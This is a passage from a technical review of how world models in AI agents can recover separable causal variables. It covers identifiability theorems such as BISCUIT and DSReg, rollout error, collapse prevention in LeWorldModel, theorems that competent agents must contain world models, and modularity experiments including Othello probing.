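Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues take another approach, which assumes that each variable depends on few others. Mixing variables usually adds dependencies, or links. In the finger-and-blocks example, the next finger position depends on one present variable, the next position of $A$ on two, that of $B$ on three and the next brightness, $L$, on one, for a total of seven links. If the model mixes $A$ with $L$, each of the two mixtures depends on three variables, $B$ on four and the finger still on one, for a total of eleven. A penalty on links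 therefore favours the unmixed version. *BISCUIT*, by Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, states that the guarantee requires that no two variables have the same parents. Sparsity can also favour the wrong part. In *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026), a sparse action mask selected an irrelevant slot every time.

### One theorem in full

BISCUIT comes closest to the situation of a robot, because the learner knows the robot's action but not which variables it affected. The theorem assumes $K$ causal variables $C_1, \dots, C_K$ and an observed action $R^t$. Each variable has two mechanisms, and a hidden switch $I_i^t = f_i(R^t, C^{t-1})$, equal to 0 or 1, selects between them:

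$$p(C^t \mid C^{t-1}, R^t) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} p(C_i^t \mid C^{t-1}, I_i^t)$$

The image is $X^t = g(C^t)$, where $g$ gives different images for different states and is differentiable almost everywhere. There are no other hidden common causes, and no variable affects another within a time step. Write $\Delta_i$ for the difference that the switch makes to the log-probability of $C_i^t$:

$$\Delta_i(C_i^t \mid C^{t-1}) = \log p(C_i^t \mid C^{t-1}, I_i^t = 1) - \log p(C_i^t \mid C^{t-1}, I_i^t = 0)$$

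A learned model of this form then recovers the true variables, up to their order and an invertible transformation of each one separately, if two conditions hold:

1. The learned model and the true one give the same $p(X^t \mid X^{t-1}, R^t)$.
2. For every previous state $C^{t-1}$ and every pair $i \neq j$, no function $b$ from $\{0,1\}$ to $\{0,1\}$ satisfies $f_i(R^t, C^{t-1}) = b(f_j(R^t, C^{t-1}))$ for all actions $R^t$.

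In addition, at least one of the following must be true:

- **Dynamics variability.** For every value of $C_i^t$, there is a previous state at which $\partial^2 \Delta_i / \partial (C_i^t)^2 \neq 0$.
- **Time variability.** For every $C^t$, there are $K+1$ previous states $c^1, \dots, c^{K+1}$ for which the $K$ vectors $v_i = \big(\partial \Delta_i(C_i^t \mid c^1)/\partial C_i^t, \dots, \partial \Delta_i(C_i^t \mid c^{K+1})/\partial C_i^t\big)$ are linearly independent.

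The block and the lamp show why having only two mechanisms per variable helps. Suppose a push raises the mean of $A$ from 0 to 1, and pressing a switch does the same for $L$. Over the four combinations of pushing and pressing, the means of $A$ and $L$ each take two values, but the mean of the rotated component $z_1$ takes the values 0, 0.71 and 1.41. A variable with two mechanisms can have at most two means, so the rotated model does not fit. With more variables, this argument can fail if changing mechanisms always alters the distributions in the same way, so the theorem requires some variability in these changes.

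A real agent meets some of these assumptions easily. It usually knows its own actions, and a few can be enough. If the switches do not depend on the previous state, four suitably different actions are enough for four variables. The effects of a collision also vary with the speeds and positions of the objects, which makes the assumption of time variability plausible.

The other assumptions are harder to meet. An agent cannot switch the mechanism of a lamp it cannot affect. Condition 2 must also hold in every state, so a finger that moves only a little at each step violates it whenever block B is out of reach. If the strength of a flick can vary, a block has many mechanisms instead of two. One camera image does not show velocities or hidden objects, and no finite training run matches the true distribution exactly. The theorem shows what kind of experience helps separate variables, but it does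 not guarantee that a particular robot will succeed.

Practical tests have had mixed results. Lippe and colleagues report that BISCUIT accurately identified the causal variables in three simulated datasets inspired by robotics. However, *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) found that CITRIS failed to recover the known factors of a simple physical system, for reasons that remain unclear.

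### Recovering the state up to a rotation, and then the parts

Two results from 2026 need no interventions. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) study encoders that make the latent states of successive observations as similar as possible while keeping their overall distribution standard Gaussian. They assume that the true variables are also independent standard Gaussians, and that they all keep the same fraction $\rho$ of their values from one step to the next. The best encoder must then equal $Qz$, where $z$ is the true state and $Q$ is a rotation or reflection.

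Nonlinear functions of the state are harder to predict than linear ones. With $\rho = 0.9$, a linear function of $z$ has a correlation of 0.9 between successive steps, compared with 0.81 for a purely quadratic function and 0.73 for a purely cubic one. Any nonlinearity in the encoder therefore makes successive latent states less similar. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds whose variables are independent and stationary with additive noise, only Gaussian ones allow linear recovery of those variables.

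Assumptions about the data matter in practice. For a simulated two-jointed arm, recovery reached an $R^2$ of 0.95 when Klindt and colleagues sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian process. On recordings of a trained policy controlling the same arm, overall $R^2$ never exceeded 0.5. The policy's data broke several assumptions, so the experiment does not show which one was responsible for the lower score.

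Some uses of a world model still work after its state is rotated. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning gives the same result in the true and the rotated state if rotation doesn't change the cost, as when the cost is distance to a goal. But following an instruction to move block A and leave the lamp alone requires separate variables for the block and the lamp.

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) recovers those variables by using which observations each one affects. Suppose block A affects 30 pixels and the lamp affects all 100, for a total of 130 links. After a rotation, both components affect all 100 pixels, for a total of 200. DSReg estimates these links and searches for the rotation that makes them sparsest. The theorem requires that each variable affect a different set of observations and that the effects do not happen to cancel out.

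In tests with encoders trained from images, DSReg recovered the variables about as well as a method that chose the rotation using the true labels. When two variables affected exactly the same observations, DSReg recovered the pair but could not separate the two, as the theory predicts. Zheng and colleagues think such pairs may not occur in the real world. But two blocks that can each slide anywhere on the same table seem to be such a pair when the observations are raw pixels, because both eventually affect the same pixels. All the tests used simulated or rendered data.

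### Keeping a slot on the same object

Identifiability theorems cover differences between whole models, but a slot can also start representing a different object partway through one video. Suppose two identical blocks slide behind a screen on parallel tracks. Block A was last visible at position 2, moving right by 1 unit per frame, and block B at position 8, moving left at the same speed. Six frames later they reappear, A at 8 and B at 2. If the model assigns each slot the block that reappears where that slot's block was last visible, the two slots swap blocks.

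A slot that predicts its block's motion while the block is hidden will have the right position when the block reappears. Differences in colour or shape also help, as does training on clips long enough to include the disappearance and the return. Sometimes, though, the images don't show which block is which. If the blocks could instead have collided and bounced back behind the screen, A would be at 2 and B at 8, and the video would look the same. Telling the two cases apart would require further information, such as a known difference in mass or a sensor behind the screen.

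Scores computed one frame at a time miss these swaps. Suppose a model outlines both blocks perfectly in ten frames but swaps their slots after the fifth. Each frame gets a perfect score on the index of agreement used for Slot Attention. Computing the index over all ten frames as one volume gives a score of about chance for two blocks of equal size, because each slot covers half of A's history and half of B's. Another way to detect swaps is to match slots to true objects in every frame and count how often the match changes.

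A swap between two slots may barely change the next predicted image and still make the answer to an interventional question badly wrong. If object A is twice as heavy as object B, and the slots have exchanged positions but kept their stored masses, the model will predict that a flick moves A four times as far as it really does.

### Errors that build up in rollouts

A slot may stay on the right object while its predicted position drifts away from the truth. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, and the transition model multiplies any error already present by at most $\lambda$. After $H$ steps the total error is at most

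$$e_H \le \epsilon\,(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^{H-1})$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound depends heavily on $\lambda$:

| Error multiplier $\lambda$ | After 5 steps | After 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 0.07 | 4.72 |

Fast collisions can amplify errors, because a small error in where two objects touch may greatly change the directions they are predicted to move. Slow pushing does not amplify errors, since the pushed block's position follows the finger's. Separate modules can limit how far errors spread. If the rule for B takes no input from the lamp, an error in the lamp's predicted brightness never affects B. When objects interact, however, errors pass between their modules just as the real influences pass between the objects.

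Researchers measure how prediction errors build up by comparing predicted and actual states at increasingly later time steps. Distances between latent states are a poor basis for comparing models, because shrinking all of a model's latent states tenfold cuts its squared error a hundredfold without improving its predictions. Measuring errors in physical quantities such as position avoids this problem.

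A common remedy for prediction errors is to make short plans and observe the environment again before replanning. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) roll their model forward five predictions, carry out the plan, and then encode a new image before planning again. Each prediction covers five environment steps, so each plan covers 25. In longer rollouts of a robot arm moving a cube, the model preserved the layout of the scene and the movement of the cube but lost finer details such as the orientation of the gripper. Replanning limits the buildup of errors but doesn't make the model more accurate, and it can't help with predicting the distant future. Training a model on its own predictions, as SlotFormer does, addresses the errors more directly.

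### Training without collapse

LeWorldModel is also a good example of stability in the engineers' sense. It belongs to a family called joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which predict the latent state of the next observation without reconstructing the image. Its encoder turns each video frame into a vector of 192 numbers, and its predictor takes recent vectors and actions and outputs the next vector. The prediction loss is

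$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Training changes the encoder as well as the predictor, so this loss does not prevent the collapse described earlier, in which the encoder gives every frame the same vector and the loss falls to zero.

LeWorldModel prevents collapse with a second term called SIGReg, which pushes the vectors in each batch towards a standard Gaussian distribution. Testing this directly in 192 dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg projects the vectors onto 1,024 random directions and tests each set of projections separately. For projections $h_1, \dots, h_n$ along one direction, the test statistic is

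$$T = \int w(t)\,\left| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{i t h_j} - e^{-t^2/2} \right|^2 dt$$

The first term inside the bars summarises the distribution of the projections, the second is the corresponding function for a standard Gaussian, and $w(t)$ is a weight. If every vector has collapsed to zero, the first term equals 1 for all $t$. At $t = 1$ the Gaussian value is 0.61, which leaves a gap of 0.39 and therefore a penalty. If every possible projection is Gaussian, so is the whole distribution. The full loss is

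$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\,\text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

where $Z$ is the batch of vectors and $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ is 0.1 by default. This is the only setting that needs much tuning. PLDM, an earlier JEPA trained from pixels, has seven loss terms and six weights to balance. On Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, LeWorldModel's losses fell smoothly while several of PLDM's were noisy. LeWorldModel also had an 18% higher success rate on that task.

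It did worse than PLDM on Two-Room, a simple task in which a dot moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that this world has too few dimensions to fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian. But a linear readout recovered the dot's position equally well from both models, so the problem may be in the dynamics or the planning.

SIGReg does not produce separable parts. A standard Gaussian looks the same after any rotation, so the penalty is the same for a vector with one component per variable as for one that mixes them all, and a flexible predictor can work equally well with either. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) adds that when the vector has many more dimensions than the world has variables, the Gaussian target does not determine which dimensions carry the information. On Push-T, linear readouts from LeWorldModel had a correlation of 0.99 with the block's position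 and 0.90 with its angle. The model is divided only in the weakest sense, because this information can be read out but no component represents only the block.

### Learning new rules without losing old ones

When an agent keeps learning, training on new data can also disrupt its parts by overwriting what it learned from old data. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and measure it by testing a model on an old task before and after training it on a new one.

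In an extreme case, a model uses one shared number $w$ to predict that either block, A or B, slides a distance $w u^2$ after a flick of strength $u$. When both blocks are light, $w = 1$ is correct. Suppose a block twice as heavy replaces A, and the agent trains only on flicks of A until $w = 0.25$. The model now predicts that a flick of strength 2 will move B by 1 unit, when B really moves 4. Mixing in an equal number of old examples of B, a remedy called replay, brings $w$ to 0.625, which is wrong for both blocks. Using separate numbers for A and B would avoid the conflict, as would using a larger monolithic network that could distinguish the blocks and kept receiving examples of both.

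VCD and COMET offer some protection against forgetting because they keep most or all of their mechanisms frozen when they adapt, so new training cannot overwrite them. But the reported comparisons measured how well these models adapted to the new environment, which is weak evidence of how much they would forget over a long series of changes. The case that modular world models forget less therefore rests more on their design than on direct measurements.

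Freezing also protects models that are not modular. SPARTAN adapts by fitting a single vector while its whole Transformer stays fixed, so restoring the old vector restores the old predictions. Modules also allow a model to keep most of its parts frozen while it learns a new rule that such a vector cannot express.

Modular models can still forget when training changes the parts their modules share. If training on new images changes the encoder so that it rotates the latent state, the frozen rule for B will receive a mixture of B and the lamp and give wrong answers. If the agent overwrites the selector that chooses among COMET's mechanisms, the old mechanisms remain intact, but the model may no longer use them correctly.

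A fair test would train a modular and a monolithic model of the same size on the same series of changed environments, with the same amount of replay, and then test both in the original environment. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) provide simulated environments suited to this in *stable-worldmodel-v1*, with adjustable properties such as mass, friction and lighting. They intend these partly for continual learning research, but their own experiment tested how one model coped with changed conditions without further training.

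## What competent behaviour implies about an agent's internal model

VCD, COMET and LeWorldModel have world models because their designers built them in. Many capable agents have no such component and map observations directly to actions. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs nothing more, since the world is its own best model. Several recent theorems challenge this view. They show what information about the environment an agent must contain if it performs well, whatever its architecture. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, calls such results selection theorems.

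Conant and Ashby made an early attempt to show that competent behaviour requires an internal model, claiming that a good regulator must be a model of its system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible follows a deterministic policy. A policy that takes the same action in every state is also deterministic, yet it contains no information about the environment. Newer theorems avoid this problem by considering the agent's regret across many tasks, which is how far it falls short of the best possible performance.

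### Agents that cope with interventions

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent that makes one decision and receives a payoff. Before the decision, someone may intervene on the environment. The interventions are local, which means they change a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as setting a lamp to bright or shifting a block by two units. They can also be mixed, which means one of several interventions is picked at random. The agent is told what the intervention is and has to choose well without retraining.

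Suppose an observer knows the payoff rule and the agent's best decision under every mixture of local interventions on the environment. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks that meet their assumptions, the observer can reconstruct the causal Bayesian network over every variable that influences the payoff.

In the earlier example of a lamp and a motor, the video frames fitted two possibilities. After someone switched the lamp on by hand, the motor ran with probability 0.8 if the lamp drove the motor and 0.5 if the motor drove the lamp. Suppose an agent wins a point for guessing correctly whether the motor is running, after a technician switches the lamp on by hand and switches the motor off with probability $q$. If the lamp drives the motor, the motor runs with probability $0.8(1-q)$, so a good agent guesses "running" until $q$ reaches 0.375. If the motor drives the lamp, the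 probability is $0.5(1-q)$, so the agent should guess "not running" for any $q$ above zero. We can therefore calculate $P(\text{motor on} \mid do(\text{lamp on}))$ from the value of $q$ at which the agent's guess changes.

An observer can still recover an approximate causal model from an imperfect agent. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every mixture, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow roughly in proportion to $\delta$ for small $\delta$, though the observer may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make decisions with low regret.

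"Almost all" excludes some finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes the spread of the payoff but not its average, so the best decision never depends on it. A bigger restriction is that the decision must not affect the payoff by changing the environment. The theorem therefore covers guessing whether a motor is running or classifying an image, but not pushing a block to a target, where the reward comes from moving the block. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, since the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs, but the current theorem excludes most of the tasks for which people build world models.

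The theorem also assumes a very capable agent, one that can cope with local interventions on every relevant variable, including ones it cannot observe. Such an agent already answers a large family of interventional questions correctly, so we would expect its decisions to contain causal information. It is more surprising that decisions about a single payoff are enough to reveal the causal relations among all the variables behind it.

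### Agents that achieve many goals

The theorem that Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 does cover agents that act on their environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent observes them fully, the rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent follows a deterministic policy and receives goals made of up to $n$ subgoals in sequence, or of several such sequences as alternatives. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. The policy then determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$, with

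$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.8 and an agent within 10% of the best success rate, the error is at most 0.06 when $n$ is 101 and 0.006 when $n$ is 10,001.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose that pushing a block moves it with probability 0.8. The agent must push it ten times from the same starting state, and its first action commits it to one of two outcomes: the block moves at most $k$ times, or it moves more than $k$ times. With $k = 7$, "more than 7" has a probability of 0.68, so the best agent picks it. With $k = 8$, "at most 8" has a probability of 0.62, so the agent picks that instead. The switch at $k = 8$ out of 10 pushes shows that the block moves with a probability of roughly 0.8. Goals with more pushes give a finer estimate.

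This test can miss rare transitions. For a transition with probability 0.001, the error bound at $n = 101$ is about 0.005, which is larger than the probability itself, so even a competent agent may know nothing about that transition. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents need no world model if their goals must all be met immediately after their first action. The transition probabilities can't be inferred even from an optimal policy for such goals.

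The experiments tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This suggested that low average regret might be enough for the method to work.

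Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free route to general agents. This is right in the sense that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can work out how the environment behaves. But they acknowledge that their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. The theorem would also apply to an enormous lookup table that lists the best first action for every goal.

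### Competence as a series of bets

Nayebi proves similar results from weaker assumptions. Regret only has to be low on average over a set of tests, the policy may be stochastic, and some of the theorems cover agents that observe only part of the state.

The argument treats each test as a bet on whether some event will happen. Let $m$ be the distance between the event's probability and one half. The better bet wins with probability $\tfrac12 + m$ and the worse one with probability $\tfrac12 - m$. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability $w$, it wins with probability $\tfrac12 + m - 2mw$. Its normalised regret, the fraction of the best possible success rate that it loses, is therefore

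$$\delta = 1 - \frac{\tfrac12 + m - 2mw}{\tfrac12 + m} = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

For an event with probability 0.8, $m$ is 0.3 and the regret is $0.75w$. A regret of 0.03 means the agent bets wrongly with probability 0.04. As a check, it wins with probability $0.96 \times 0.8 + 0.04 \times 0.2 = 0.776$, which is 3% less than 0.8.

The same regret is much weaker evidence when the event is close to a coin flip:

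| Probability of the event | Regret per unit of wrong-bet probability | Wrong-bet probability at a regret of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

Nayebi therefore sets a minimum margin $\gamma$ and draws conclusions only about bets with $m \ge \gamma$. On those bets, regret is at least $c(\gamma) = 4\gamma/(1+2\gamma)$ times the probability of betting wrongly. If the average regret over all bets is 0.03 and half of the bets have a margin of at least 0.3, the average probability of betting wrongly on that half is at most $0.03/(0.5 \times 0.75) = 0.08$.

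When the agent observes the full state, Nayebi applies this to the same kind of choice between "at most $k$" and "more than $k$" successes in $n$ attempts. The average error in the recovered transition probabilities is then at most

$$\frac{t_\gamma}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\bar\delta}{c(\gamma)} + O\!\left(\frac1n\right), \qquad t_\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}}$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average regret. With $\gamma = 0.3$ and $\bar\delta = 0.03$, the first two terms come to 0.24 for $n = 100$ and 0.06 for $n = 10{,}000$. Longer goals cannot bring the bound below 0.04, because the second term does not depend on $n$. This differs from the worst-case theorem, in which long enough goals make up for any failure rate below 1.

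A bound of 0.06 on the average error may be less useful than it looks, because the average covers every possible next state. In an environment with 20 states, the transition probabilities average 0.05, so estimating them all as zero would give an average error of only 0.05. Informative bounds for large environments need much lower regret.

### Agents that observe only part of the state

When an agent can observe only part of its environment, each of Nayebi's tests specifies a sequence of actions and an event in the observations that follow, such as a block appearing when the robot lifts a screen. The agent bets on whether the event will occur, and then the actions are carried out.

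These bets show only whether a probability is above or below one half. An agent should bet the same way on an event with probability 0.6 as on one with probability 0.9, and Nayebi proves that even perfect betting does not determine the probabilities. They can be estimated by letting the agent choose between the event and lotteries with known chances of winning. Suppose ten lotteries have chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the event has probability 0.8, an optimal agent prefers it to the eight lotteries with chances up to 0.75. The estimate is the fraction of lotteries the agent turns down, which here is 0.8. With $K$ lotteries and an average regret of $\bar\delta_K$, the mean squared error is at most $2\bar\delta_K + 1/(4K^2)$. For ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.25 if the regret is 0.03, and at most about 0.07 if the regret is 0.001.

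A related theorem shows that an agent with low regret must have a memory that distinguishes between histories that end in the same observation but make different outcomes likely. Suppose two histories end with the same camera image of a screen, but a block probably slid behind the screen in the first, and someone probably took it away in the second. If the robot lifts the screen, a block appears with probability 0.8 after the first history and 0.2 after the second. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories has to bet the same way on whether a block will appear. Its probabilities of betting wrongly then add up to 1, so its regret averages at least $0.75/2 = 0.375$ over the two histories.

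One corollary covers hidden changes in the rules. If someone may have glued the block down, and the right bet depends on whether they did, the agent's memory must distinguish the two situations. Nayebi compares such lasting variables to emotions, which also affect behaviour across many tasks, but makes no claim about subjective experience.

The table compares the main assumptions and conclusions.

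| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues | Nayebi |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent must do well | One decision after any mixture of local interventions | Goals with up to $n$ subgoals | Bets about the effects of actions |
| Regret | Low under every intervention | Low for every goal | Low on average |
| Can actions affect the payoff through the environment? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden variables | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed in some theorems |
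| What an observer can recover | Approximate causal network | Approximate transition probabilities | Transition probabilities, or predictions of observations |

### Which causal questions the recovered model answers

A transition model recovered in this way can be used to answer questions about the agent's own actions, provided that choosing an action counts as an intervention. Nayebi states this assumption explicitly and adds any mismatch to the error bound.

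Counterfactual questions remain open, as in the earlier example of the oily table. Each of Nayebi's bets pays out according to what happens after the actions actually taken. Two explanations that make the same predictions for every sequence of actions therefore lead to the same bets, so success at betting cannot distinguish between them.

The recovered model also leaves out causal relations between parts of the state within a single time step, such as those between a lamp and a motor that can affect each other. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing which one affects the other, but it needs to know once a technician starts switching the lamp by hand. Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. This gap is important for modular world models because their separate mechanisms distinguish one causal direction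 from the other.

### A model of the environment, the agent or both

These theorems rely on testing the agent with many different goals, which gives more information than watching it follow one fixed policy. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of model that an internal state could be used as. A model of the environment predicts observations for any sequence of actions, and a model of the agent predicts actions for any sequence of observations. A joint model predicts the actions and observations that the agent and environment produce together.

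Their example shows how much these can differ. The environment has a hidden bit. One action resets the bit to a fair coin flip, and another holds it fixed. After either action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. Suppose the readings are right 80% of the time. After a reset, one reading of 1 makes the probability that the bit is 1 equal to 0.80. If the agent then holds the bit, a second reading of 1 raises the probability to 0.94, and a third raises it to 0.98. The agent could hold the bit forever, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states to cover all the possible beliefs.

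Now suppose a simple controller resets the bit, holds it once or twice, and then resets it again. Long runs of holding never happen, and the joint model needs only five states. Baltieri and colleagues also define a model of the environment restricted to actions that the controller might take. They prove that the joint model always determines this restricted model, which has at most one more state than the joint model. The extra state stands for "this action never happens here". In the example, the restricted model has six states.

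A compact latent state learned from an agent's own behaviour may therefore describe the agent and its environment together. Such a state can predict that behaviour perfectly but be unable to predict what would happen if the controller held the bit ten times. Anyone who finds a world model inside a trained agent needs to check whether it describes the environment alone or the agent and environment together before using it to predict the effects of interventions.

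### Does competence require separate parts?

One of Nayebi's corollaries seems to bear directly on modularity. Suppose the tests fall into separate blocks, such as tests about block B and tests about the lamp, and tests in block $i$ make up a share $p_i$ of the total. Let $q_i$ be the probability that a randomly chosen pair of histories leaves the agent with the same memory although a random test from block $i$ calls for opposite, confident bets. Then

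$$q_i \le \frac{2\bar\delta}{p_i\, c(\gamma)}$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average regret over such pairs. As regret approaches zero, memory must keep the distinctions needed in every block. Nayebi calls this informational modularity.

The bound is much weaker for rare tests. Suppose the regret is 0.03, the margin is 0.3, and 90% of the tests are about block B and 10% about the lamp. Then $q_i$ is at most 0.09 for block B and at most 0.8 for the lamp, so the bound barely restricts the agent's memory of the lamp.

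A single entangled vector would satisfy the corollary if it kept all the distinctions. Suppose block B has ten possible positions and the lamp has ten brightness levels. An agent could number the 100 combinations from 0 to 99 in a random order and store only that number. No two combinations share a number, so $q_i$ is zero for both blocks of tests, and the policy can recover both the position and the brightness. Yet no part of the number represents block B or the lamp, and adding 1 to it might change both. In general, if one memory satisfies the corollary, so does any one-to-one recoding of it.

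The proof also works for any division of the tests into non-overlapping groups, because it applies the theorem about memory to each group separately and uses no other fact about the groups. Someone could sort the tests into two groups at random and derive the same inequality, though nobody would expect the agent to have a module for each group.

The corollary therefore shows only that the necessary information is present. This is weaker than the weakest kind of division described earlier, which also required the information to be easy to read out. In the discussion, Nayebi also lists modular decomposition among the consequences of task demands and predicts modular specialisation in capable systems. That may be true, but it does not follow from the theorem. Richens and Everitt's result has a similar limit. Their observer recovers a causal network with a separate factor for each variable, but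 the agent may store the same information in another form.

A proof that competence requires separate components would need another assumption under which entangled memories are worse, such as limited computation, a penalty on connections, or a need to relearn one rule from very little data.

### When two agents must have the same memory

Another of Nayebi's corollaries compares two agents that face the same tests, with regret approaching zero for both. Low regret requires each agent's memory to separate every pair of histories that call for opposite, confident bets. The corollary also assumes that each memory is minimal, meaning that it separates two histories only if some test gives them different answers ("yes", "no" or "too close to call"). Each memory therefore makes exactly the distinctions that the tests require, and each can be computed from the other.

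The corollary depends heavily on the assumption that each agent's memory is minimal. If one agent remembers the colour of the table, which is irrelevant to every test, and another forgets it, nobody can compute the first agent's memory from the second's. Trained networks often keep information they do not need, and they can achieve low regret without discarding it. The corollary also assumes that whenever two histories differ on any test, there is some test on which the agent should bet confidently one way after the first history and the opposite way after the second. This excludes histories that differ only in that one makes an event likely and the other leaves it uncertain.

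Even with these assumptions, the agents need not share any parts. One could store B's position and the lamp's brightness separately, while the other stored a single number from 0 to 99, with each combination of position and brightness randomly assigned its own number. A table could convert either memory into the other. Identifiability is therefore a much stronger property.

### Environments that vary in modular ways

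An older line of research concerns what could make a network's structure modular, and not only its information. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modular systems evolve when goals keep changing but share the same subproblems. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) describes their simulations, in which logic circuits and small neural networks evolved modularity when the goals varied in this way, but not when they varied randomly. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

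The neural networks received input from a "retina" of eight pixels and had to recognise certain patterns on its left and right halves. The goal alternated between detecting a pattern on both sides and detecting one on at least one side. A modular network can process each half separately and change only the last step when the goal changes.

CallumMcDougall (2022) and two collaborators tried to replicate the retina experiment in *Selection Theorems*, a series of posts, and mostly failed. Their networks remained tangled under both fixed and alternating goals, across many settings. They had simplified the method for choosing which networks reproduced, and they did not attempt the experiment with logic circuits. They suggested that switching repeatedly between the same two goals might favour tangled networks that are good at that particular switch. Goals that never repeat would better test whether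 modularity helps with unfamiliar changes.

Other results are mixed. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* found no increase in modularity in simulated gene networks with alternating targets, even when only half of the target changed. Its networks differed in several ways from those in an earlier study that did find an increase. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that varying goals produced modular networks on the retina task, though less so when the goals changed slowly. The effect therefore seems to occur in some simulations but to depend on how they are set up.

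Clune and colleagues were mainly interested in another explanation for modularity, the pressure to keep wiring short. They kept the goal fixed and favoured networks with shorter total wiring as well as better performance. They measured modularity with a score called $Q$, which compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. A network made of two equal halves with no connections between them has a $Q$ of 0.5.

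| After 25,000 generations with a fixed goal | Performance and connection cost | Performance only |
|---|---|---|
| Median $Q$ | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 56% | 0% |
| Median performance | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The networks evolved with a penalty on connections also adapted faster. When Clune and colleagues switched networks that had perfected the "both sides" goal to "either side", those with the penalty needed a median of 3 generations to adapt, and those without it needed 65. For the switch from "either side" to "both sides", the medians were 12 and 222.5.

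The theorems about competence lack a premise that could favour separate storage, such as a penalty for connections. An agent makes the same bets whether it stores two quantities separately or as one scrambled number, but the scrambled version may need more wiring to decode. But a connection penalty also raised the modularity score $Q$ on a task with no separable subproblems, in which the network had to tell whether any four pixels were on. The rise was smaller than on the ordinary retina task, which suggests that part of the effect comes from the structure of the problem and part from the penalty alone.

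Some evidence suggests that the same pressure works in reinforcement learning. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) added a penalty for connections while training agents on navigation tasks. In two of the tasks, separate modules for moving along the two axes emerged consistently. In another, some networks lost their connection to one of the actions, though the remaining actions still divided by axis. Raising the penalty too far made the agents rely only on information about the goal, and eventually their performance collapsed. These modules choose movements but do not predict their effects, so they are evidence about modular policies more than about modular world models.

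## Separable parts in networks that were not designed to have them

The theorems about competent agents leave open how a network arranges the information it needs. Researchers can study this directly, because they can read and change every number that a trained network computes. Much of this work started with networks that play the board game Othello.

### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and a move can flip the opponent's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a GPT-style language model trained on lists of moves until it could continue a game with legal ones. The model never received a picture of the board. The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict what was on each square from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a game. Nonlinear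 probes succeeded, but linear ones did poorly. In at least some situations, changing the activations to represent a different board also changed the model's moves to match.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed why linear probes had failed. The network labels each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. Suppose one number in the activations is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so no fixed weight on that number can pick out black discs. With relative labels, linear probes could read the board, and the researchers could control the model's moves by adding simple vectors to its activations. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and found that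 they learned very similar features of the board.

### Three ways to look for parts

A linear probe predicts some quantity $y$ from the activations $h$ as $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$. A high score shows that the information is present and easy to read, but the network may not use it. Suppose a network stores the lamp's brightness in one activation, and every later layer gives that activation a weight of zero. A probe can read the brightness perfectly, although none of the network's predictions depend on it. A low score is also inconclusive, since the researcher may have chosen the wrong labels, as happened with black and white discs.

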